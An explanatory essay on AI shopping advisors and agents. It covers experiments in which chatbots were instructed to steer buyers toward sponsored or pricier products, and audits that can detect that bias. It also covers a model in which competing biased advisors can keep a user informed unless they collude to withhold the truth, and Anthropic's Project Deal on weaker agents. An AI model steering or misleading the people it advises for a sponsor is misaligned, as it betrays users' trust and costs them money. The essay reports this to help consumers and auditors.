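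An experiment described in ProMarket comes closer to measuring a loss. Its 265 participants had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive products. People who relied on AI advice tended to spend more without getting better quality. Two of the three chatbots had no instruction to raise spending, so higher spending doesn't prove that a sponsor influenced the advice.

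In the other experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom talk for up to ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants then said which they would want to buy, though nobody bought anything. The assistant had instructions to favor *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others, by stressing the favored novel's strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying.

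Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choices of about 36% of participants. There was no neutral assistant for comparison. If a neutral one would have produced results between the two, the steering moved choices by about 18 points, averaged across the two directions.

Despite the paper's title, about 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of those correctly named the book it favored. They were still more likely to choose that book. However, the instructions told everyone that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and participants could earn £2 for correctly answering the questions about steering. Some may have worked out the steering only when asked. They also had little reason to resist it, because no money depended on which book they chose.

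In both experiments, people who knew that the chatbot had a commercial motive still followed its advice. A shopper who knows about the motive doesn't necessarily know which book an impartial advisor would have recommended. An audit can compare the chatbot's recommendations with an impartial advisor's.

### An audit that a user group could run

Ideally, an auditor would send identical requests to two versions of an advisor that differ only in whether a sponsor has an interest in the answer. A provider could arrange this by switching the sponsorship on and off. A consumer group usually can't, but it can give the advisor descriptions of two similar laptops and swap the brand names at random. It can also compare answers before and after a sponsorship begins.

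Both substitutes are imperfect, because a brand name can be a legitimate reason to prefer a laptop and the provider may update its model at about the time the sponsorship starts. The group should put the same requests to an advisor that has no deal with the sponsor. If the sponsor's laptop gains 12 points with the sponsored advisor and 4 with the other, only the 8-point difference needs explaining.

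The audit itself could run as follows.

1. Decide in advance what to count, for example how often the advisor's first choice is the sponsor's product. A group that checks 20 different outcomes at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm.
2. Write several hundred realistic requests for which both products would be reasonable. Repeating one laptop question 390 times would only show how the advisor answers that question.
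3. Send each request to both versions in a new conversation, in random order, with the products listed in random order too.
4. Have someone score the answers without knowing which version produced them.

The number of requests depends on how small a bias the group wants to detect. Suppose an unsponsored advisor would choose the sponsor's product 50% of the time, and the group wants to detect a rise to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which corresponds to the value 1.96 in the standard formula. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which corresponds to 0.84. The number of requests per version is then

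n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 answers per version is a sensible target, or 780 in total. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per condition to detect a difference of about 10 points. Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many answers, so a rise from 50% to 55% needs about 1,560 per version.

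If the advisor chose the sponsor's product 195 times out of 390 without the sponsorship and 234 times with it, the estimated bias would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. If it chose the product 195 times in both cases, the interval would be about −7 to +7, so there could still be a small bias, which in a popular advisor can be worth a lot of money to a sponsor.

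The group should also check more than the advisor's first choice. In the eBook experiment, listing sponsored books first made little difference, but the wording made a large one. An audit that recorded only the order of the products would have missed the main effect. Software can easily count the words and caveats given to each product and record which questions the advisor asks.

The Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection has tried a simpler check. It asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy and told them to justify their recommendations transparently. According to Swissinfo, the answers were very different, and neither chatbot clearly explained how it had reached its conclusion. These results are a good reason to be cautious, but they are not evidence of a conflict of interest, because two honest advisors can disagree and the same chatbot may give a different answer if asked again.

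An audit run from new accounts can't detect steering that depends on what an advisor has learned about a particular user. Volunteers could look for such steering by repeating part of the audit from their own accounts.

### When competing advisors make up for each other's biases

A user who can't find an impartial advisor might consult several biased ones. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions this works as well as consulting one perfectly loyal advisor.

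In the paper's model, a user has to choose an action without knowing the full situation. Several AI advisors know more, but each has its own goals for what the user does. Each advisor's provider first commits to how its AI will behave in conversation, as a company does when it releases a model. The user learns how each AI behaves, talks to them and chooses. The paper looks at Nash equilibria, where no provider can gain by changing its AI while the others keep theirs the same.

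The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisors' goals matches the user's. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a in situation y, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the values to the advisors. There must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and situation

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest mismatch. The user doesn't need to know the weights, and no single advisor has to be close to loyal.

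The paper's example is a doctor who gets advice from AI systems that drug companies sponsor. Each AI's goals include both the patient's benefit and getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. As an illustration, suppose there are two drugs and two types of patient. Only the AIs can tell the types apart, and 60% of patients are type 1. Each AI scores a prescription by the patient's benefit, plus 20 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug or minus 20 if she prescribes the rival's.

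| | Type 1, drug A | Type 1, drug B | Type 2, drug A | Type 2, drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient (the doctor's goal) | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Value to company A's AI | 100 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Value to company B's AI | 60 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Average of the two AIs | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

Both AIs are badly biased, since each prefers its sponsor's drug for every patient. But their biases cancel out, so the average of their preferences matches the doctor's goal exactly and ε is zero.

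Without useful advice, the doctor does best by prescribing drug A to everyone, for an average benefit of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. If she knew each patient's type, the average would be 80. Company A's AI gets 88 on average when she always prescribes drug A and only 84 when she knows the types, so it gains by not revealing them. If it were her only advisor, the average benefit would stay at 68. But company B's AI gets 48 when she always prescribes drug A and 76 when she knows the types, so it gains by telling her the truth.

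Honest advice raises the doctor's result by 12 points. The average of the AIs' goals is the same as her goal, so honest advice must also raise their results by 12 points on average. In this case, one AI loses 4 points and the other gains 28. The proof of the theorem applies the same reasoning in general. Whenever the user does worse than she would with a loyal advisor, at least one of the AIs can gain by becoming honest, so the situation is not an equilibrium.

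Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

- If a loyal advisor could lead the user to her best action, then consulting all the biased advisors gives her nearly the same result in every equilibrium. She loses at most 2ε. If the mix of goals were off by up to 3 points in the example, she would get at least 74 instead of 80.
- A less calculating user can also do nearly as well. She honestly reports her current estimates during the conversation and tends to choose better options without always choosing the best. This version requires that what she knows and what the advisors know overlap in a particular way, so that each adds less once she has the other.
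- If the user evaluates all the advisors first and then uses only the best one, she again loses at most 2ε compared with a loyal advisor. This works even if a loyal advisor could not have led her to the best action. The advisors she rejects must still care about what she does, as a drug company would.

The guarantee for the less calculating user is weak in practice. If she has two options and wants to estimate the value of each to within 10 points out of 100, with 95% probability, the paper's formulas allow for up to 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations might reach that accuracy much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

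Choosing one advisor after an evaluation is more realistic, because an audit can serve as the evaluation. Collina and colleagues simulated this version in small games with up to six advisors. In most cases, adding a second advisor benefited the user substantially.

The researchers also tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person's goals better than any single AI. They gave 100 versions of a model differently worded instructions and had them judge ethical scenarios and rate movies. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single version on the ethical judgments and 71% less on the movies. However, they chose the weights using known answers, which a user doesn't have. A simple average did worse than the best single version on the movies, so averaging five chatbots' answers is not a substitute for competition between them.

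### Shared biases, side payments and other failures

The condition fails when all the advisors are biased in the same direction. If every shopping advisor earns a commission, they all gain when the user buys something. No weighted mix of their goals can then match the interests of a user who would be better off buying nothing.

In the drug example, suppose there is also a cheap generic that would be worth 90 points to some type 1 patients. Both AIs value a prescription for it at 40 points less than the patient does, perhaps because generics push down the price of all branded drugs. For these patients, company A's AI gets 100 points from drug A and 50 from the generic, while company B's AI gets 60 from its rival's drug and 50 from the generic, so neither gains by mentioning the generic. Every mix of their goals undervalues the generic by 40 points, and the best choice of c only reduces ε to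 20. The theorem then guarantees only that the doctor loses at most 40 points, which is of little use to her. An advisor that gains from sales of the generic would help much more than a third advisor with a branded drug to sell.

Random biases are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out, though this can take many advisors. Under the paper's formula for independent errors, an equal mix of 254 AIs is enough to keep ε below 10 points with 95% probability in a problem with two drugs and two types of patient. The formula is cautious, so fewer may be enough. But real advisors often learn from similar data, and several shopping apps may run on the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

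Collusion is a separate danger, since a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider acting alone. In the original example, company A gains just 4 points from keeping the doctor ignorant, which is too little to pay company B to keep quiet. Suppose drug A is so profitable that company A's AI adds or subtracts 80 points instead of 20. The condition still holds exactly, with a weight of 0.2 on company A's AI and 0.8 on company B's. But if the doctor gets honest advice, company A now loses 52 points and company B still gains only 28. Company A can pay company B the equivalent of 30 points to keep quiet. Both companies are then better off than if the doctor knew the truth, while she stays at 68.

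The model also assumes that the user understands how each advisor behaves and draws the right conclusions from its advice. Most participants in the eBook experiment did not even notice that the chatbot was promoting certain books. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylized and that real providers may not reach an equilibrium in such a complicated game.

An ordinary user can still apply the theory by finding out who pays a second advisor before consulting it. A store's chatbot and a competitor's chatbot each have a reason to criticize the other store's prices, but two chatbots that earn commissions from the same store don't have that reason.

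### Legal and technical remedies

Disclosure is the most familiar remedy and already has some legal basis. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers advertising on online platforms. In 2024, Werner and colleagues found it unclear how either law applied to shopping chatbots. They also interpreted the EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative techniques, as exempting advertising. Clearer rules would help researchers and journalists find out who pays whom, but the eBook experiment suggests that labels alone won't protect most shoppers.

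Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, letting independent auditors inspect a chatbot's instructions, and limiting the persuasion techniques it may use. None of these is an existing legal duty. To separate recommendations from commercial goals, one system could pick products without knowing who the sponsors are, and another could then add clearly marked ads. The first system could still have a bias from its training. Inspecting the instructions wouldn't reveal that bias, so auditors would also have to test what the chatbot recommends.

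A fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put a client's interests first, goes further. Lawyers and trustees already have this duty, but a company doesn't normally take it on just by offering a shopping chatbot, so extending it would generally require new law or a contractual promise. Under the duty, a hidden commission would be a breach even if the user couldn't prove that a particular recommendation was bad. One objection is that companies could ask users to consent to the conflict of interest in terms of service that few people read. Another is that steering would remain hard to prove if the company denied it, although an audit like the one above could provide evidence. The duty also fits sycophancy poorly, because the provider may have no conflicting payment to disclose.

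The European Law Institute has drafted model rules on digital assistants for consumers. The institute is independent and can't make law, so its rules are binding only if legislators adopt them or companies write them into contracts.

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar have proposed "agent advocates", AI agents that work for users instead of for platforms. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), which Kolt and Lazar co-wrote, develops the case for them. Such agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and coordinate complaints from many users, giving ordinary people some of the help that wealthy people already get from lawyers and brokers.

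An agent that follows the user's instructions may still serve its provider's interests. Muse acts on its user's instructions, but Meta plans to charge businesses fees. An agent funded by subscriptions has less reason to favor a store, though it could still be sycophantic. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that keeping agents reliably aligned with their users' interests is still a central challenge.

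Websites can also refuse to deal with an advocate. In the United States, many ban automated access in their terms of service, and courts have often supported them. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a court granted a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues think the case suggests that courts may require an agent to have permission from both the user and the website. They argue that people should normally be able to use an agent for anything they are entitled to do themselves, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means. This would be a new right, and stores would obviously object if agents overloaded their servers or made fraud easier.

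They also want agents to tell websites what they are doing and for whom, which would help a store distinguish a shopper's agent from a malicious bot. But a store that recognizes the agent can also use what it has learned from bargaining with thousands of copies of that agent. The agent could limit this advantage by proving that a real customer authorized it while keeping the customer's name and its underlying model private.

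## Unequal access to good advisors and delegates

A right to use an agent does little for a family that doesn't have one, or whose agent is much weaker than its insurer's. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sorts such differences into availability, quality and quantity. The paper covers people, firms and states in general, but these three dimensions also apply to a household dealing with a company.

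### Availability, quality and quantity

Availability means whether the household can use an agent at all. Someone has to offer one, the law has to permit it, and the household has to be able to afford it, understand it and use it in its own language. If the task is to log in to the insurer's website and file a claim, a chatbot that only answers questions doesn't count as an agent, and the insurer may block agents that try.

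People without an agent of their own may end up using the seller's. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* contrasts "bring-your-own" agents with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent gives people access to a delegate, but it may put the platform's interests ahead of theirs.

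An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition, meaning how it tends to behave. An agent can be strong in some of these and weak in others. A household's agent might reason as well as the insurer's but have no access to a database of repair costs. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can only give advice.

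Quantity is the number of agents each side can run. A household can use several to collect quotes at the same time, but the benefit soon shrinks. Suppose repair shops charge between $60 and $100 for the same job, with every price equally likely. The lowest of n quotes is then, on average,

60 + 40/(n + 1)

One quote averages $80. The best of three averages $70, the best of nine $64, and the best of 39 $61, so most of the saving comes from the first few agents. But a firm with many agents can have each one try a different offer on a different customer, then use the most profitable offer on everyone.

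Sharp and colleagues add that all three dimensions matter more to people who depend on their agents. A family that can call a lawyer can recover from a bad answer about an eviction notice more easily than a family with nobody else to ask.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much users lose by having a weaker agent in a market with real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000, and the employees met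 to hand over the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. Only one version led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know which model they had. This design let the researchers compare how the same person did, and what the same item sold for, with each model.

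| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 points | 0.378 |

Relative to the mean price of $20.05, Opus sellers got about 13% more and Opus buyers paid about 12% less. These differences look larger against the median price of $12, which was lower because a few expensive items raised the mean, but the mean is the fairer comparison because the effects are averages too. Individual differences could be much bigger. For example, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

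Two extra deals per person is a lot, since participants averaged about 5.4 deals in the real market. But more deals aren't always better for the user, as when one agent bought its user a snowboard just like the one he already owned.

Participants seemed not to notice the disadvantage. Afterwards, Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets and asked for ratings. On a scale where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who ranked their results and had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

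This evidence is weaker than it sounds. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 41% to 78%. The fairness averages could also hide a difference, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's advantage when buying would cancel its advantage when selling. The rankings covered everything people bought and sold, so someone might reasonably prefer the market where they paid $2 more for a lamp they really wanted. Still, a user who relied on feeling satisfied would have been unlikely to discover the loss.

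### How far the result applies to firms

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Nobody had much reason to deceive anyone or manipulate another person's agent. Both models date from 2025 and come from the same developer, which has an interest in showing that its stronger model is worth paying for. The price comparisons cover only items that sold, and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, which would make the price effects look larger than they are.

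No agent represented a firm, which is the biggest limitation for households facing AI systems that out-reason them. A retailer has sales records and can rehearse against popular agents, so a weak agent might lose much more than 12% to it. But a supermarket with fixed prices doesn't haggle, so a weak negotiator would lose nothing there.

Simulated sales give some support to the general finding. In the experiment where delegates sometimes overspent their budgets, Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers. Weaker sellers made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

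### Skill at instructing an agent

People with the same agent may get very different results. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and another for a seller, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting them. They earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 of surplus their agents won on average. Other participants negotiated the same sale themselves.

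Although all participants had the same goal and the same facts, their agents' deals varied at least as much as those of the people who negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in the agents' results, even though the agents had no information about those characteristics. Statistical summaries of the wording of participants' instructions explained 63%.

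The ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal, which Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency", may not follow familiar patterns of advantage. *Agentic Interactions* reports that when agents negotiated for people, differences associated with gender and personality were sometimes the reverse of those between human negotiators. In one example from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by the company eLLMo, women did worse than men when they sold a car themselves, but their selling agents did better than men's. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter.

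Small differences in agents' skill could cost a household more here than in Project Deal because the purchase is larger. A buyer whose agent wins 40% of a $4,000 surplus instead of 50% gets $400 less.

### Why instructions seemed not to matter in Project Deal

Anthropic's researchers looked for a similar effect and did not find one. They had Claude read the interviews and identify participants who asked for aggressive bargaining. Those instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or the price a buyer paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After the researchers accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions in this experiment and notes some tension with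 Imas and colleagues' findings.

The two studies conflict less than they seem, because Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions. Asking for aggression may be a poor way to get a better deal. MIT Sloan describes a competition in February 2025 in which people refined instructions for AI agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, which many entrants had expected to win. In Project Deal, a useful instruction about when to walk away could have made a large difference, but comparing aggressive and friendly agents would not have revealed it.

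The interviews may also have made skill at writing instructions matter less. Imas and colleagues' participants had to write a whole strategy, whereas in Project Deal Claude asked the questions and the company turned the answers into instructions. Someone who writes poor instructions may still answer "What is the lowest price you would accept?" well. If so, a short interview would be an easy way to reduce inequality between users, but neither experiment tested this.

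The evidence that instructions have no effect is also weak. Buyers with aggressive agents paid $0.56 more on average (p = 0.778), which is consistent with anything from saving about $3.30 to paying about $4.50 more. The $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus lies inside that range, so the data can't show that the choice of model matters more to a buyer than instructions do. Participants also chose their own bargaining style, and those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways.

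Findings about models also conflict, since Imas and colleagues report in their slides that better models made "not much of a difference". Their agents had detailed strategies and a single price to settle. Project Deal's agents worked from brief interviews and had to find partners among hundreds of listings, which probably gave a stronger model more room to help. Better instructions may therefore help more than a better model when a user wants to haggle over one car, and the reverse may be true when a user leaves an open-ended search to an agent.

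### What free and paid agents offer

The price gap between OpenAI's consumer plans has widened. In January 2026, the most expensive ChatGPT plan for individuals cost $200 a month, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Go in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists one at $500.

| ChatGPT plan | Price per month | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Basic model and limited use |
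| Go | $8 | About ten times as many messages as the free plan |
| Plus | $20 | Stronger reasoning and more use of the agent mode |
| Pro 100 | $100 | The strongest reasoning models and much more use |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More use than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The most use, and a faster version of the Astra model |

Access can shrink even when the price stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI halved the amount of use included in Pro 200 without changing its price, starting on 30 October for existing subscribers.

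Whether a better plan is worth the money depends on how much a household buys at negotiable prices. Suppose moving from the free plan to Plus saved 12% on such purchases, as having Opus did for buyers in Project Deal. Plus costs $240 a year, so it would pay for itself once the household spent $2,000 a year on them. Pro 500 costs another $5,760 a year. Even if it saved a further 12%, the household would need to spend $48,000 a year on negotiable purchases to cover the extra cost. These figures are only illustrative, since the 12% comes from comparing Opus with Haiku, not two ChatGPT plans. The more expensive Pro plans mainly add usage and speed, which someone who negotiates three or four times a year hardly needs.

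Someone about to buy a car can also subscribe for a single month, and even a small reduction in the car's price would cover the $20 fee. But a firm can spread its costs much further than any household can. An insurer that spends $6,000 a year on a better agent and uses it with 10,000 customers pays 60 cents per customer.

### Whether cheap agents narrow the gap

In the optimistic case, cheap agents make it worthwhile to do things most people now skip. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives finding contractors, comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease as examples. Wealthy people can already pay someone to do these things. Sharp and colleagues also think a "good-enough tier" may handle most everyday tasks if extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains.

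Some evidence suggests that help from AI benefits weaker performers most. In the Diplomacy experiment, beginners with advice played at about the level of experienced players, and Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which the productivity of less experienced staff rose most. However, those people were using AI as a tool in their own work, and Sharp and colleagues think the pattern may not continue when agents do the whole task. In a negotiation, one side's better agent can also leave the other side with less.

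In the pessimistic case, companies will give everyone basic agents and reserve the most valuable abilities for paying users. Poorer users might also get less loyal agents. When OpenAI announced in January that it would test ads on the free plan, it promised to keep them off Plus and the more expensive plans, according to Tech Times. Ads don't necessarily influence an agent's recommendations, but if they did, the people affected would be those who can't pay $20 a month for Plus.

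These arguments partly concern different gaps. Suppose a buyer without help pays $99, a free agent gets the price down to $80 and a premium agent gets it down to $75. Both agents narrow the gap between households and the firm. Their effect on the gap between households depends on what help households had before. If rich buyers already had a human broker who got them a price of $75, free agents shrink their advantage over other buyers from $24 to $5. If nobody had any help, the new agents create a $5 gap between households with premium agents and those with free ones.

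Cheap agents will probably narrow both gaps when the task is to look up prices, find fees or fill in forms. But in bargaining, a free agent can fall further behind each time the firm improves its own agent.

### Baseline agents, public agents and matched agents

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone should have an agent good enough to be really useful, even if some people have better ones. The idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice requires a fair distribution of "primary goods", the things people need whatever their aims in life. They leave open how good the baseline agent should be.

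For a household, the baseline could consist of tests, such as whether the agent finds every fee in a set of phone contracts, refuses any price above the user's limit and keeps a home address private. These standards could stay much the same from year to year, but a standard for bargaining would have to rise as firms' agents improved. If the government never updated it, it would soon be guaranteeing an obsolete agent. The baseline could also include an interview like the one in Project Deal, because a good agent is less useful to someone who can't instruct it.

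A government could subsidize private agents or provide its own. A subsidy of $20 a month for a million households would cost $240 million a year. It would let people switch providers, but the money could go to companies that also earn commissions from stores, unless the government required subsidized agents to be loyal to their users.

A public agent wouldn't need commissions. Sharp and colleagues suggest that such agents could fill in forms and look for unclaimed benefits. They also warn that governments have a mixed record with digital services, and that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and lock people in. A public agent would also have a conflict of interest when a family wants to challenge a government decision. It would therefore be safer to let people take their subsidy to an independent agent, and to use the public one mainly where private agents are unavailable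 or low-quality.

Some public money is already going into research on how AI delegates could work. The British research agency ARIA has a program that envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives", able to negotiate and check things on their behalf. The program does not promise to give everyone such an agent.

A third remedy is to match the two sides' agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat agent design as a game in which each party designs the agent that is best for itself, and show that the result can be bad for the group as a whole. They argue that a mediator could change the incentives. A marketplace could mediate by requiring the buyer's and seller's agents to run on equally capable models, much as Anthropic did in the two markets where everyone had Opus.

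Matching the two sides' models would have removed the disadvantage of having Haiku, but it would do much less for a household facing a firm, because the firm would still have its data and staff to write instructions. Imas and colleagues' results suggest that instructions alone can produce large differences. Liang and Xu found that even identical models may not divide the surplus equally, so a marketplace that picked the model could favor one side.

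Limits on the firm's agent would also be hard to enforce, since the firm could do its analysis elsewhere and pass the agent a price. Matching makes the most sense in markets like Project Deal's, where people trade with one another and the operator already runs all the agents. For households facing firms, a good baseline agent and the option to shop elsewhere would probably help more than matching.

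### Detecting a loss that nobody feels

Someone whose agent pays $99 for an item they like has no sign that another agent would have paid $80. The simplest check is to give two agents the same request and have each bring back its best offer. Only one of them should be able to pay, or the user may end up buying the item twice. The user takes the better offer, and the savings can cover the cost of the test.

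For a fair comparison, the user should give both agents the same price limit and compare total costs for the same item, including fees and warranty. If both agents approach the same store, the user should toss a coin to decide which goes first, since the store may treat the second request differently.

One purchase says little about which agent is better. In Project Deal, 44 items sold in both mixed markets with Opus as the seller in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, with a p-value of 0.011. These figures imply that the difference for a single item typically strayed about $9 from the average, so luck often outweighed the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, a tester would need about

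n = (2.8 × 9.1 / 3.64)² ≈ 49

items, each negotiated by both agents. Here 2.8 is the sum of the two values used for the audit, 1.96 and 0.84.

Few households negotiate over 49 items, but they can count how often each agent gets the better price. If two agents were equally good, a particular one would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six of six comparisons. It would win at least four about a third of the time, so a 4–2 result is very weak evidence that one agent is better. Consumer groups could pool results from many volunteers. They could also publish the price differences between free and premium agents on standard tasks, as Sharp and colleagues propose.

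A user can also have both agents bargain with another AI that plays the seller. This costs little and reveals differences in bargaining skill, though not in how well the agents find sellers. Neither test reveals a weakness that both agents share. If they run on the same model, or both ignore small local shops, their offers may agree and still be poor, so at least one price is worth checking by hand.

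The same method can test the user's instructions. For example, the user could run a free and a paid agent through enough simulated purchases to get reliable averages, testing each agent with the user's own instructions and with a consumer group's template.

| | User's own instructions | Consumer group's template |
|---|---|---|
| Free agent | $94 | $86 |
| Paid agent | $92 | $85 |

With these results, the template saves $7 or $8 and the paid agent saves only $1 or $2. The user should keep the free agent and change the instructions.

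## Arms races and other responses by the other side

A household that gets a better agent may save money at first, but sellers might respond by upgrading their own agents, making worse offers to anyone represented by an AI, or refusing to deal with agents at all. Some large companies have started blocking agents.

### When both sides upgrade

Project Deal, Anthropic's market with stronger and weaker agents, gives a rough idea of what an upgrade is worth. Sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. If each upgrade has the same effect whichever model the other side has, the two effects nearly cancel when both sides upgrade, and the price rises by only $0.23.

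The table compares each outcome with a deal between two weaker agents, for an upgrade that costs each side $1 per deal.

| | Seller keeps the weaker model | Seller upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer keeps the weaker model** | No change | Price rises by $2.68. Buyer loses $2.68, seller gains $1.68 |
| **Buyer upgrades** | Price falls by $2.45. Buyer gains $1.45, seller loses $2.45 | Price rises by $0.23. Buyer loses $1.23, seller loses $0.77 |

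Upgrading leaves the buyer $1.45 better off and the seller $1.68 better off, whatever the other does. If both follow their own interests, they both upgrade and end up worse off than if neither had. Together they pay AI companies $2 to move the price by 23 cents. They could agree not to upgrade, but neither can easily check which model the other is using.

The same trap exists for any cost between $0.23 and about $2.45 per deal. If the upgrade costs less than $0.23, the seller is slightly better off when both upgrade. Between $2.45 and $2.68, only the seller upgrades. A better model can restart the process, because whoever doesn't buy it falls behind.

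The assumption that the effects can simply be added may well be wrong. Anthropic's estimates are averages, and an upgrade may be worth less against a strong counterpart. If it saved the buyer only $0.80 when the seller had already upgraded, the buyer would not pay $1 for it. There would be no arms race, but the buyer would still pay $2.68 more than before the seller upgraded. The $0.23 is also very uncertain. Judging from the p-values, and treating the two estimates as independent, the price after both sides upgrade could be anywhere from about $3 lower to about $3 higher than before.

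The two sides rarely face the same costs, either. A household that pays $20 a month for a better agent would need nine deals of this size each month to recover the fee, while a firm with thousands of customers might pay only 60 cents per deal. For purchases this small, the firm may upgrade while most households don't, which would leave the firm $2.08 better off per deal and the household $2.68 worse off.

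### When better agents on both sides are worth the cost

The upgrades are wasteful only to the extent that the agents bargain over a surplus that would have existed anyway. Upgrades that lead to additional deals create new surplus. In the $100 purchase, each sale creates a surplus of $40. If each side pays $1 per deal for a better agent, the two sides together spend $40 over 20 deals, so the upgrades pay for themselves if at least one of those 20 deals would not have happened without them.

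Project Deal offers some hope of this, because people made about two more deals each when they had the stronger model. But each item could sell only once, so a stronger agent may have bought items that a weaker agent would otherwise have bought for its own user. The extra deals don't show how many more there would be if everyone upgraded.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) discuss both sides of widespread adoption. They expect AI agents to dramatically reduce the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how these costs shape markets. A buyer who wouldn't spend two hours looking for the $80 shop can send a delegate, and the shop gains a customer too. Similarly, the trading game with delegates gave some sign that good proposals from an AI could benefit players who weren't using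 one.

Cheap agents could also make new kinds of markets possible. Shahidi and colleagues point to lower costs of finding out what people want, enforcing contracts and verifying identities. For example, a city could match tenants with apartments by asking every tenant to rank all the vacancies. Few people would rank 50 apartments by hand, but a delegate with accurate information about its user's preferences could do it in seconds.

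The paper sets two problems against these gains: congestion and price obfuscation. Congestion arises when making contact becomes so easy that everyone does it too much. Suppose a market has 50 tenants and 50 landlords. When tenants write their own messages, each contacts four landlords, so a landlord receives four messages on average. With delegates, each tenant might as well contact all 50. A landlord who spends five minutes on each message then needs more than four hours instead of 20 minutes, and can no longer tell who really wants the apartment. No tenant can solve this by holding back, because a tenant who contacts only four landlords competes with 49 others who contact everyone. Landlords may buy AI systems to sort the messages, which starts another arms race. A platform could instead limit each tenant to ten applications, so that applying would again be a sign of real interest.

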